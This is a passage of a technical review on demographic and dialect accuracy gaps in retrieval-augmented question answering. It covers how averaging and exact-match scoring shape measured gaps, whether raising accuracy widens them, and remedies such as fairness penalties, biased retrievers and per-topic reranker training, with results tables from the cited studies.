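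| Topic | Gap on RoMQA (points) | Gap on TREC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | +2.11 | +3.85 |
| Computer science | −0.72 | +0.02 |
| Former countries | −1.21 | +0.83 |
| Human rights | −3.56 | −0.73 |
| Literature | +0.24 | −0.31 |
| Medicine | +0.46 | +3.43 |
| Netherlands | +1.94 | −0.49 |
| Sociology | −0.92 | +3.96 |
| Southeast Asia | −4.09 | +0.43 |

The size and direction of the gap in the RoMQA column depend on how it is summarised. Pooling all the questions gives a gap of about 0.1 points in favour of men, because the topics with the most questions largely offset each other. Averaging the nine gaps gives 0.64 points in favour of women, and averaging their sizes, ignoring their direction, gives 1.69 points. A developer could therefore describe the same answers as nearly neutral or as having a typical gap of almost two points.

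Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with a more striking average of 0.04 points in favour of women, but that figure matches only five of the nine topics. Cancellation also matters much less on TREC, where most of the larger gaps favour men. The average gap there is 1.22 points when the signs are kept and 1.56 when they are ignored.

Wu and colleagues pool 48 topics in their published gaps, so the method they find fairest in a given setting may just be the one whose gaps happened to cancel out most across topics. Their table has no breakdown by topic, so readers can't check whether this happened.

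Averaging the gaps without their signs stops random errors from cancelling, so a system with no real preference would still appear to have a gap. To limit this, Park and colleagues kept only topics where the gap had the same sign in two separate samples of candidates, on both RoMQA and TREC. Nine of 16 topics passed. A topic with no real gap would pass about a quarter of the time, so about four would pass if none had a real gap. Some of the gaps are therefore probably real, but the filter tends to remove topics with small gaps, so the remaining nine may overstate the typical gap.

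The direction of a gap also seems to depend on the questions. Only three of the nine topics (actors and filmmakers, human rights, and medicine) have a gap in the same direction on RoMQA and TREC. On sociology, the system favours women by 0.92 points on one dataset and men by 3.96 points on the other. The two widest gaps on RoMQA are for human rights and Southeast Asia, which have only 15 and 21 questions. A result such as "favours women on human rights" may not hold for new questions.

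### Correct names that exact match rejects

Accuracy gaps can also arise when a metric marks correct answers wrong. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) give the example of a model that answered "Tim Cook" when asked who runs Apple. The only accepted answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so exact match marked the model's answer wrong.

To measure how often this happens, they looked up each accepted answer in Freebase, a large public knowledge base, and added any other names that it listed. For TriviaQA, they used a list of alternative names from Wikipedia that came with the dataset. They then scored the same models again:

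| Dataset | Original exact match (%) | With alternative names (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 | 4.8 |
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 | 0.7 |

The gain is largest on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are names of people, places or other entities. Si and colleagues checked 50 answers per dataset that had been rescored from wrong to right, and judged 47 to 50 of them correct. Most of the rise therefore corrects a scoring error that had made the original scores too low.

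Exact match would affect the measured gap between groups if it rejected correct names more often for some groups than for others. Suppose a system identifies the right person on 80% of questions about each of two groups, but exact match rejects 5% of the correct answers for one group and 15% for the other. The scores are then 76% and 68%, a gap of 8 points, even though the system is equally accurate for both groups. If the knowledge base lists alternative names only for the first group, and accepting them recovers all of that group's rejected answers, the gap widens to 12 points.

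Groups could plausibly differ in this way, because names from languages written in non-Latin scripts often have several English spellings, and women are more likely than men to change their surname when they marry. Si and colleagues did not break down their results by group, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown.

In a regression on TriviaQA results, Gor and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of accepted answers went with about 41% higher odds that the system's answer would count as correct. Part of this may be because famous people have more recorded names and are also easier to identify. But if one group has fewer recorded names, its exact-match score could be lower even if the system identifies its members equally well.

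The problem is probably smaller in the questions that Wu and colleagues wrote, because each question names both candidates and the system only has to copy one name. But their rankings still depend on the accuracy score. They also scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which gives partial credit for matching words. By that score, Selective-Context is the most accurate method for gender in S3 and S4, where Zero-Shot and Naive have the highest exact match. Selective-Context isn't the fairest method in either setting.

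## Does raising accuracy cause the gap?

Developers raise accuracy by changing the documents, the retriever, the language model or its training. Each of these changes may also affect the gap between groups independently of its effect on accuracy. If higher accuracy itself widened gaps, every method of raising it should widen them, so if some methods widen gaps and others narrow them, the methods are responsible.

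### Supplying the right documents

Wu and colleagues know that a perfect search for their two-candidate questions would return the documents about the two candidates. This let them raise accuracy without changing the model. They ran two of their six methods on questions for which both the man and the woman are relevant, with two documents per question. They first used E5-base-v2 to choose the documents, then supplied the correct pair themselves, with either the man's or the woman's document first.

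| Method | Documents | Exact match (%) | GD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Retrieved | 87.9 | +4.2 |
| Naive | Correct, man's first | 96.4 | −13.3 |
| Naive | Correct, woman's first | 96.8 | −0.9 |
| Selective-Context | Retrieved | 85.8 | +3.8 |
| Selective-Context | Correct, man's first | 95.4 | −18.8 |
| Selective-Context | Correct, woman's first | 95.4 | 0.0 |

GD is again the share of correct answers that name only the woman minus the share that name only the man, so a negative figure favours men.

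The correct documents raised exact match by roughly nine points whether the man's or the woman's came first. The gap switched to favouring men and became three to five times as wide when the man's document came first, but almost disappeared when the woman's did. Two systems can therefore have about the same accuracy even if one has a gap of nearly 19 points and the other has almost none.

The order of the documents isn't the only influence, since swapping them doesn't put women ahead by the margin men had. For Naive, the average of −13.3 and −0.9 is −7.1, so the model seems to favour men by about 7 points, and the order adds or subtracts about 6. For Selective-Context, both effects are about 9 points, so they cancel when the woman's document comes first.

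This gives some support to the claim that raising accuracy widens the gap. If a developer found the correct documents but put them in random order, accuracy would rise and the gap would grow from about 4 points in favour of women to about 7 or 9 in favour of men. But the gap would come from how the model processes a pair of documents, and reordering them changes the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

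### Changing the retriever, the number of documents and the generator

Wu and colleagues also varied the parts of the pipeline one at a time and concluded that the retriever affects fairness and exact match more than any other part. With BM25, answers leaned towards women. With E5-base-v2 they were closer to balanced, and with its larger version, E5-large-v2, every method leaned towards men.

The larger retriever was worse at finding the right documents. Wu and colleagues measured this by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 if the right document comes first, ½ if it comes second and so on, then averages over the questions. These are the figures for Selective-Context with five documents:

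| Retriever | Men's documents | Women's documents |
|---|---|---|
| E5-base-v2 | 0.434 | 0.543 |
| E5-large-v2 | 0.242 | 0.204 |

The score fell by 44% for men's documents and 62% for women's. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger retriever has more potential for bias because it captures more complex relationships. But here the larger gap came with poorer retrieval, so this is not a case of a developer giving up fairness to gain accuracy.

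Retrieving more documents raised accuracy and narrowed the gap. When Naive went from two documents to five, its exact match rose from 87.9% to 90.5% and its gap shrank from 4.2 points to 2.2, although it changed direction. For Selective-Context, exact match rose from 85.8% to 88.2% and the gap fell from 3.8 points to 0.8. With a single document, most methods strongly favoured women, plausibly because one document usually supports only one candidate and E5-base-v2 ranks women's documents higher. FLARE's results barely changed, because it rarely retrieved the right documents regardless of the number retrieved.

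Replacing the generator gave a less clear result. When Wu and colleagues replaced Llama 3 8B with the 70B version, exact match stayed roughly the same and answers shifted towards men. Park and colleagues made the same replacement on RoMQA and also tried Qwen2.5 7B. The next table again shows the average size of the gap over their nine topics, regardless of which group it favours.

| Generator | Accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) |
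|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.3 | 3.02 |

Accuracy and the gap rise together across the three models, as they would if higher accuracy caused larger gaps. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and the models differ in training as well as accuracy. The direction of the gap also fits poorly with the idea that models gain accuracy by following majority patterns. The 70B model favoured women on all nine topics, by 0.9 to 5.1 points, although the candidates in the test include about 17,000 men and 11,000 women. The same model favoured men in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

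### Training a reranker for correct answers alone

Park and colleagues ran the closest test of the causal claim as a baseline for their own method. They used RRPO, which trains a reranker on feedback from the generator. The reranker received a reward of 1 when the generator replied "Both", the correct answer to every question, and 0 otherwise. The training took no account of gender, and the retriever and generator stayed the same.

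On RoMQA, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.1%, and the average gap between groups went from 1.69 points to 1.70. On the TREC questions, accuracy stayed at 89.9% and the gap at 1.56 points. Because accuracy didn't change on TREC, only the RoMQA result can help show whether raising accuracy widens the gap.

The gap could stay the same as accuracy rises. This may be because more than half of the system's errors before this training favoured neither men nor women. It named only the man on 9.3% of the RoMQA questions and only the woman on 9.2%, but on another 23.3% it replied "Neither" or that it had too little information. A reranker that found more informative documents for those 23.3% could raise accuracy without changing the balance between men and women.

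The average gap did not change, but the gap widened on six topics and narrowed on three. The largest change was on Southeast Asia, where it narrowed from 4.1 points to 3.2. Without that topic, the average gap would have risen from 1.40 points to 1.52. That rise is still tiny, and chance alone would often produce a six-to-three split.

A more serious limitation is how Park and colleagues chose the settings for each baseline. Among the settings that lost at most half a point of accuracy, they took the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of questions. A developer who cared only about accuracy would take the highest-scoring setting, which may have a wider gap. The experiment shows that training for correct answers can raise accuracy a little without widening the gap, but optimising harder might still widen it.

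### Retrieval and agreement with stereotypes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, ran seven models with and without retrieval. They measured accuracy on CRAG, a benchmark of 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge. To measure fairness, they showed each model 1,000 stereotyped sentences about race, gender, age and six other attributes, asked whether it agreed, and counted how often it did. This count measures agreement with stereotypes, not the gap in answer accuracy between groups.

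The next table gives the results when BM25 searched web pages.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval (%) | Accuracy with retrieval (%) | Agreement without retrieval (%) | Agreement with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.2 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.1 | 24.6 | 5.9 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.4 | 26.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.1 | 34.0 | 29.8 | 22.7 |
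| GLM-4-Flash | 10.2 | 24.4 | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 23.4 | 31.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Retrieval made every model more accurate, but it increased agreement with stereotypes in the first three models and reduced it in the other four. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini each gained about eight points of accuracy, but agreement rose by 9.3 points in Llama 3 8B and fell by 7.1 in GPT-4o mini. GLM-4-Flash had the largest gain in accuracy and the largest fall in agreement. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in agreement is about −0.2, which is close to zero.

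Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size and suggest that small models cannot detect or correct for bias in the retrieved documents. The three models that got worse are small. But OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini, and the models also differ in how their developers trained them to respond to offensive statements. The pattern also weakens with another source of documents. When BM25 searched Wikipedia, Mistral's agreement fell from 33.5% to 32.0%.

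Zhang and colleagues also ran every model with Contriever, so their tables allow a second comparison, in which only the retriever changes. BM25 gave higher accuracy than Contriever in all 14 comparisons (seven models on two sources) and lower agreement with stereotypes in 12 of them. Agreement was tied in one of the remaining two and 0.1 points higher with BM25 in the other. For Llama 3 8B on web pages, BM25 was 3.2 points more accurate and agreement was almost 10 points lower.

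Accuracy and agreement were measured on separate sets of questions, so neither can have caused the other in these experiments. Adding documents affected both. The test also doesn't control for models answering "yes" more often when given any text, which could explain part of the smallest model's rise in agreement from 2.3% to 40.7%.

### Answering instead of saying "unknown"

Retrieval might increase bias even if every document is fair. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Free Lunch*, using BBQ with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two older Llama models. They built the document collection by turning BBQ's questions and answers into short texts, so that they could control what share was biased.

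Even when all the texts were unbiased, bias increased in most categories for the GPT models, with consistent increases for age, gender and socio-economic status. The models chose "unknown" less often and biased answers more often. Hu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text makes a model more confident, so it picks a specific answer where it would otherwise have given a neutral one.

A model that names someone on more ambiguous questions could show a wider gap even if the same share of those answers follows the stereotype. In an invented example, a model names someone on 20% of ambiguous questions, and 70% of those answers follow the stereotype. It then gives stereotyped answers to 14% of the ambiguous questions and the opposite answers to 6%, a difference of 8 percentage points. If it names someone on 40% of the questions with the same 70:30 split, the difference doubles to 16 points.

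On questions that do have an answer, the same tendency to give a definite answer raises exact match, because a refusal counts as wrong. A developer who tuned a system only on answerable questions would see only the benefit. This is probably the most convincing explanation of how pursuing accuracy could widen the selection gap, and it fits the rise in stereotyping that Glaese and colleagues saw in Sparrow. It depends on the test having too few questions whose right answer is "unknown".

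The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary documents. Hu and colleagues made their unbiased texts from BBQ's clear questions, whose correct answer always names a person. A model given five of these texts before an ambiguous question had five examples of similar questions with definite answers and none with the answer "unknown", so it may have copied that pattern. News articles or encyclopedia entries would not provide the same cue.

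The study also offers a different explanation for why weak models sometimes look fairer. On BBQ, the Llama models had lower bias scores than the GPT models, but they got fewer than half of the questions right, and the smaller Llama model refused 10% of the questions even without retrieval. Answers close to random do not lean towards any group. As a model starts to understand the questions, its accuracy rises and any preference it already had becomes visible. Comparing weak and strong models would then show accuracy and bias rising together even if raising accuracy had not created the bias.

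### Larger models and unequal progress

For several years, the main way to raise accuracy was to train larger models on more text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to find out who benefits from this. They used three collections of training text and varied the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) a hundredfold, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text, and compared each group's loss with that of a baseline group:

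G(F) = E(group) / E(baseline) = γF^Δβ

Here F is the compute, γ sets the initial disparity, and Δβ is the difference in how fast the two losses fall. If Δβ is negative, the group catches up as models grow. If it is positive, the group falls further behind in relative terms, even though its loss also falls.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, models trained on one of the collections started with losses 16% to 29% higher on other subjects than on science and mathematics. By 10²⁰ training operations, the difference was within 5% for every subject area. Held and colleagues also showed that loss on these questions predicts accuracy well, so the gaps in accuracy should shrink too.

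Not all varieties of English caught up with US English. Held and colleagues tested the models on written English from the United States and ten other places. The models predicted all of it better as compute grew, but improved at different rates. The next table gives the change in the disparity with US English for each tenfold increase in compute, with the range across the three training collections.

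| Variety | Change per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3–0.5 |
| Singapore | 0–0.1, roughly flat |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3–0.8 |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5–0.9 |

In one collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but by the end Singaporean English was about 2% behind US English and Nigerian English about 5%. If the Nigerian trend continued for another five tenfold increases, it would add between 1.5 and 4 points, though this is a long extrapolation from small models.

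Varieties with more English speakers online at the time of the original sampling improved faster (correlation 0.82 to 0.84). This resembles the majority-pattern explanation, since better-represented groups gain more from the same improvement. Held and colleagues then separated the effects of model size and amount of training text. Making the model larger while keeping the amount of text fixed changed how the varieties performed relative to each other. Training a model of fixed size on more text improved all of them at nearly the same rate.

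The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) infers from this that data may not be the main cause of unequal progress. That inference goes too far, because the experiment changed how much text the models read but not the share that came from each country, and the correlation with online speakers suggests that this share matters. An earlier study of two model families, *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024), reports that the differences between countries barely changed with model size within a family, so the effect of size may also depend on which models are tested.

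Predicting text, answering questions about it or for the people who write it, and recognising its variety of English are different tasks. A model can confuse two similar varieties and still serve both sets of speakers well. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified Canadian English only 33% of the time and labelled 31% of the Canadian dialogues as American. Yet Canadian English is also the variety whose disparity with US English shrank as Held and colleagues' models grew.

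The answer also depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model gets 40% of one group's questions wrong and 44% of another's, and a better model gets 10% and 12% wrong. The accuracy gap has halved, from 4 points to 2, but the second group's error rate was 10% higher than the first's and is now 20% higher. Held and colleagues use ratios because small differences in loss can matter a great deal in strong models. Someone who uses the accuracy gap could report the same progress as convergence between the groups.

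### The same problems in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) measured accuracy directly on more recent models. She gave eight models about 1,200 problems in algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning, each in both Standard American English and African American English. The models answered once with step-by-step reasoning and once without it.

| Model | Standard, with reasoning (%) | African American, with reasoning (%) | Gap with reasoning (points) | Gap without reasoning (points) |
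|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

All eight models did worse in African American English. When the models reasoned, their accuracy was almost unrelated to the size of the gap (rank correlation −0.19). The larger model had a narrower gap than the smaller one in the GPT, Llama and Gemma families, but a wider gap in the Qwen family, both with and without reasoning.

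Adding reasoning is a good test of the causal claim because it raises accuracy a great deal while the model and the problems stay the same. Average accuracy in Standard American English rose from 51% to 77%, but the average gap stayed about the same, going from 3.3 points to 3.5. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in the other four. None of these changes exceeded 1.8 points, and chance could produce changes of that size with this many problems.

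The four kinds of problem show different patterns that are lost in the average. The next table shows Yang's results averaged over the eight models. The accuracy figures are for the Standard American English versions.

| Problems | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Gap without reasoning (points) | Gap with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 76 | 86 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
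| Logic | 67 | 73 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 93 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 56 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Without reasoning, the models failed nearly all the planning problems in both dialects, so there was almost no room for a gap. A gap appeared when they began to solve these problems. In mathematics, the gap shrank as the models went from solving about half the problems to solving most of them. As the limits on the size of a gap would suggest, the same improvement in a system can widen or narrow the gap, depending on where accuracy starts.

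The relative gap in GPT-5.5's error rates is larger with reasoning. Without reasoning, it got 36.7% of the standard versions wrong and 40.4% of the African American English versions, about 10% more. With reasoning, it got 8.9% and 12.0% wrong, about 35% more. Speakers of African American English would get far fewer wrong answers with reasoning than without it, but the percentage by which their errors exceed other users' would be higher.

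Yang also tested whether the gap comes from how models split words. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and most tokenisers split African American English into slightly more of them. When nine small models read the problems one character at a time instead, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so tokenisation does not explain it.

She then compared gradients, which are the changes that training on a text would make to a model's internal settings. The two versions of a problem gave less similar gradients than two unrelated documents in Standard American English. What a model learns from standard text may therefore transfer poorly to the other dialect, which would let accuracy rise faster for speakers of the standard one. But gradient similarity did not predict whether a model solved a problem in both dialects. The overall correlation was −0.01, and correlations were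 weakly positive in some models and weakly negative in others.

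## Can gaps be narrowed without losing accuracy?

Some ways of raising accuracy widen the gap between groups and others leave it unchanged, so developers can also look for changes that narrow the gap without lowering accuracy. Researchers have tried such changes in training, the retriever, document ranking, and the generator and its answers.

Most of these methods have an adjustable strength, which makes them hard to compare. In the text classifiers discussed in *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023), a stronger setting typically makes the groups more equal but lowers accuracy. One method can therefore look fairer than another just because its developers chose a stronger setting. Han and colleagues recommend comparing the whole range of results that each method can reach. The studies of question answering mostly report one setting per method, so it matters how the researchers chose it.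 Park and colleagues chose the setting for each remedy by the same rule they had used for RRPO, allowing accuracy to fall by at most half a point.

### Training that gives small groups more weight

Training for the lowest average error favours the larger group when a model cannot fit both. The simplest remedy is to rebalance the data. If there are 900 examples from one group and 100 from another, counting each of the 100 nine times gives the groups equal weight.

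Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), adjusts the weights as training goes on. It gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error, in order to minimise

max over groups g of (average error on g)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* tested this on the photographs of birds and celebrities and on the pairs of sentences. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points and average accuracy stayed high, but only when the method was combined with a strong penalty on large weights or training was stopped early. Without either, the models memorised their training examples, so no group did worse than the others in training and the method had none to prioritise.

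A third remedy adds a penalty for unequal accuracy to the quantity that training minimises. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025), in *Fairly Accurate*, use

total loss = sum of the groups' errors + λ × sum over all pairs of groups of (error of one − error of the other)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained a classifier to detect which of seven racial groups a social media post is about, with and without the penalty. They report balanced accuracy, the average of two figures: accuracy on posts about the group and accuracy on all other posts.

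| Group | Without penalty (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 86.9 | 83.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 83.4 |
| Latinx | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| Asian | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| White | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| Native American | 65.0 | 79.0 |

With the penalty, the gap between the best and worst group shrank from 21.9 to 5.5 points, and the average rose from 77.3% to 82.0%. The share of wrong labels also fell, from 7.65% to 6.85%. The same network could therefore do much better than it did without the penalty. But the two groups that had the best results without the penalty each lost between 1.5 and about 3 points.

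A penalty of this kind closes only the gap it measures. Gupta and colleagues give an example with 200 posts, of which 100 are about one group and 20 about another. A classifier detects 80% of the posts about each group and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so it satisfies equalized odds. Its accuracy is 75% for the first group and 71% for the second, because the second has more posts that the classifier can wrongly flag. They conclude that equalized odds and equal accuracy are compatible only if the groups come up equally often or the classifier guesses at random. This conclusion is too strong, since a classifier that is right on 80% of the posts about each group and 80% of the rest has 80% accuracy for every group. In practice, though, removing one of these gaps will often create the other.

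In *Fairly Accurate*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) applied a two-group penalty to hate speech detection. Classifiers for this task flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. The researchers' method produces a series of models, ranging from the most accurate to the most equal, and the developer chooses among them. With three types of network, they report better combinations of accuracy and equality than earlier methods.

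All these tests used classification tasks, and applying the methods to question answering would be harder for two reasons. A developer would need to know which group each piece of training text concerns, and ordinary web text has no such labels. Giving a group's text extra weight also can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain, which may be why models do so badly on Nigerian statistics.

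### Training the retriever

A developer who cannot retrain the language model can still change what it reads. FairFT, a method that Zhang and colleagues developed, trains the retriever to find documents that lead the model to a fair reply. For each training question, it does the following:

1. The retriever finds 20 documents, and the method converts their similarity scores into probabilities.
2. The language model reads the question with one document at a time. The method records how likely the model is to give the fair reply, such as disagreeing with a stereotype, and converts these figures into probabilities too.
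3. Training adjusts the retriever to bring the first set of probabilities closer to the second.

The language model itself does not change. Zhang and colleagues trained on a different set of stereotypes from the one they used for testing.

With Contriever searching web pages, FairFT cut Llama 3.2 1B's agreement with stereotypes from 57.1% to 24.2%, and accuracy barely changed (11.9% to 11.8%). But turning retrieval off would have cut agreement to 2.3% and lowered accuracy by only another 0.6 points. FairFT reduced agreement only slightly in the other two small models, from 39.6% to 38.6% for Mistral 7B and from 25.0% to 24.7% for Llama 3 8B.

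Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, biased the retriever to offset the generator's bias. They asked 145 questions whose answer could be a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The system's score is the share of answers naming a woman minus the share naming a man, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If every answer names one person, a score of −0.6 means 80% name men and 20% name women. With an ordinary retriever that returned one document, six language models scored between −0.51 and −0.66.

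They found that the system's score R rises in a nearly straight line with the retriever's score E, which they calculate in the same way from the documents it returns:

R = sE + c

Here s is how strongly the model follows the documents, and c is the lean that remains when the documents are balanced. The system's lean, R, is zero when the retriever's score, E, equals −c/s. If s is 0.8 and c is −0.3, a perfectly balanced retriever would leave the system at −0.3, and only a retriever that favours women, with a score of 0.375, would bring it to zero.

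To make such retrievers, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small retriever on pairs in which a document about a woman counted as the better result. The version that offset the lean of Llama 3.1 405B had a score of 0.32, meaning it returned a document about a woman roughly twice as often as one about a man. It has 109 million parameters, less than 1/3,000 as many as the Llama model.

Search quality changed very little. On standard search tasks, the original retriever scored 0.526 on a measure of how relevant the first document is, and the retrievers that balanced the six models scored between 0.519 and 0.528. Accuracy on a separate set of Wikipedia questions also stayed about the same after light fine-tuning but fell after heavier training.

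Two methods that need less computation did not work as well. Shifting each query towards the word "female" could balance the system, but it lowered relevance to between 0.38 and 0.42. Choosing at random among the top three or eight documents changed almost nothing, because most of those documents were about men.

The balance results partly from selection. Kim and colleagues trained 60 retrievers for this task, tried 20 on the test questions, and identified the score at which the system would be neutral. They acknowledge that they offer no way to choose the right retriever before deployment, and the right one differs between language models. For one model, Qwen 2 7B, no retriever could offset a lean towards liberal answers, because the documents had too little influence on the model's answers.

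### Changing the order of the documents

A generator reads only the first few documents, so their ranking matters as much as the search. Normally a search returns the same five documents whenever someone asks the same question, and an equally useful document in sixth place never reaches the generator. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, fill each place at random instead, with better chances for documents with higher scores:

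P(document d comes next) = exp(s_d^α) / sum of exp(s^α) over the remaining documents

The scores s range from 1 to 2. A high α nearly always gives the usual ranking, and an α of zero makes every order equally likely.

They tested 12 combinations of retriever and generator on tasks that personalise a model's output using a person's earlier documents. Two of the tasks were identifying which paper an author would cite and writing a news headline. On these two tasks, mild randomness in the ranking produced output at least as good as the fixed ranking did in 20 of 24 comparisons, although only three of the gains were statistically significant. Nearly uniform randomness produced worse output in all 24, significantly so in 21.

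Mild randomness therefore need not lower quality. But Kim and Diaz measured fairness between individual documents, not demographic groups, and did not test question answering. If most of the top documents are about men, shuffling them still gives the generator mostly documents about men, as Kim and colleagues found. In the clinical system that Lunardi and colleagues tested, heavy randomness also removed all the accuracy that retrieval had added.

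A system can directly control the mix of groups in the documents it retrieves if those documents are labelled by group. ReFaRAG, an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues, splits the collection by group, searches each part separately, and picks the document from one part or the other with a set probability. It needs no training, but they tested it only on political leanings and with only one retrieved document.

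Their newer method, FARO, handles several documents and adds gender. It first runs the system with many different mixes and fits the equation

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

R is the lean of the answers, Eₚ is the lean of the documents in position p, wₚ is the influence of that position, and b is a constant. FARO then looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted R between −0.1 and 0.1. To do this, it adds to or subtracts from each document's relevance score according to the document's group and the influence of its position.

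Retrieval can greatly increase gender bias. On questions asking for a notable person in one of 55 occupations, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.07 without retrieval, close to balanced. With one retrieved document it scored −0.80, choosing the man 90% of the time, because the search results were equally skewed towards men.

The equation predicted the lean of new mixes well in 17 of 24 settings, and FARO reduced the lean substantially in most settings. The equation's predictions were worst for Gemma 2 9B with five documents on the gender questions, probably because that model refused to answer more than half of them. The questions have no single right answer, so Zhao and colleagues measured the relevance of the documents instead of the accuracy of the answers. Their results show that a system can be more balanced and still use relevant documents, but not that its accuracy would stay the same.

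Park and colleagues measured both the gap and accuracy for several remedies, using the same questions and the same generator, Llama 3 8B. The gaps below are again averaged by size over nine topics, regardless of which group each gap favours.

| Method | Gap on RoMQA (points) | Accuracy on RoMQA (%) | Gap on TREC (points) | Accuracy on TREC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.69 | 55.1 | 1.56 | 89.9 |
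| Gender-balanced documents | 1.93 | 55.4 | 1.12 | 92.1 |
| Retriever fine-tuned towards one gender | 1.62 | 54.3 | 1.43 | 89.9 |
| Self-debiasing | 1.74 | 54.9 | 1.66 | 89.4 |
| Separate reranker for each topic | 0.83 | 55.2 | 0.94 | 90.2 |

Gender-balanced retrieval limits how many of the five documents can be about one gender. It narrowed the gap on TREC by more than a quarter and raised accuracy there by 2.2 points, the largest gain in the table, but it widened the gap on RoMQA.

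Park and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the document collections. On TREC, 32% of the original top-five results were not about a person. Balancing the genders may have replaced some of these with biographies, which are more useful for a question about two people. Every RoMQA document is already about a person, so balancing may mostly have replaced one irrelevant person with another. If so, the gain on TREC came largely from the added biographies, and a developer might get it without considering gender.

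Kim and colleagues' approach of fine-tuning the retriever narrowed the gap only slightly because it pushed all topics in the same direction. On RoMQA, most topics that favoured women moved towards men, as intended, but most that already favoured men came to favour them more. Fine-tuning a separate retriever for each topic worked better, with a gap of 1.18 points and an accuracy of 54.8%.

### A separate reranker for each topic

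The most successful method in the table trains the reranker to correct each topic in the direction that the topic needs. It has four steps:

1. **Find the direction.** The system answers a separate set of questions on each topic. If it names men alone more often than women alone, the topic's direction is towards women, and vice versa.
2. **Test each document.** For each training question, the generator reads each of the 30 retrieved documents by itself and answers five times. If it names only the woman in four of the five replies, the document's vote share for the woman is 0.8.
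3. **Build pairs.** The method discards documents that never lead to a single name. It then pairs documents with different vote shares for the group that the topic disfavours, and marks the one with the higher share as preferred. Each question supplies at most four pairs, and pairs with a larger difference are more likely to be among them.
4. **Train the reranker.** Training raises the score of the preferred document relative to the other, without letting either move far from its original score.

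Nobody has to label the documents by gender, because the generator's own replies show which candidate a document supports.

The fourth step uses a Bradley–Terry loss, a standard way to learn scores from comparisons. If the reranker gives the preferred document a score of x and the other a score of y, the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(x − y) + (λ/2) × [(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and x₀ and y₀ are the scores before training. The formula leaves out a constant that Park and colleagues use to scale x − y. The second term, which they call the anchor, penalises movement away from the original scores.

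Suppose both documents start with a score of 2 and λ is 0.3. The next table shows the loss before training and after two possible changes.

| Preferred document | Other document | First term | Anchor term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

A moderate change lowers the total, but a large one raises it despite separating the documents more clearly, so the reranker keeps most of what it had learned about relevance. For each topic, Park and colleagues tried several values of λ and several learning rates, then used their half-point rule to choose the combination.

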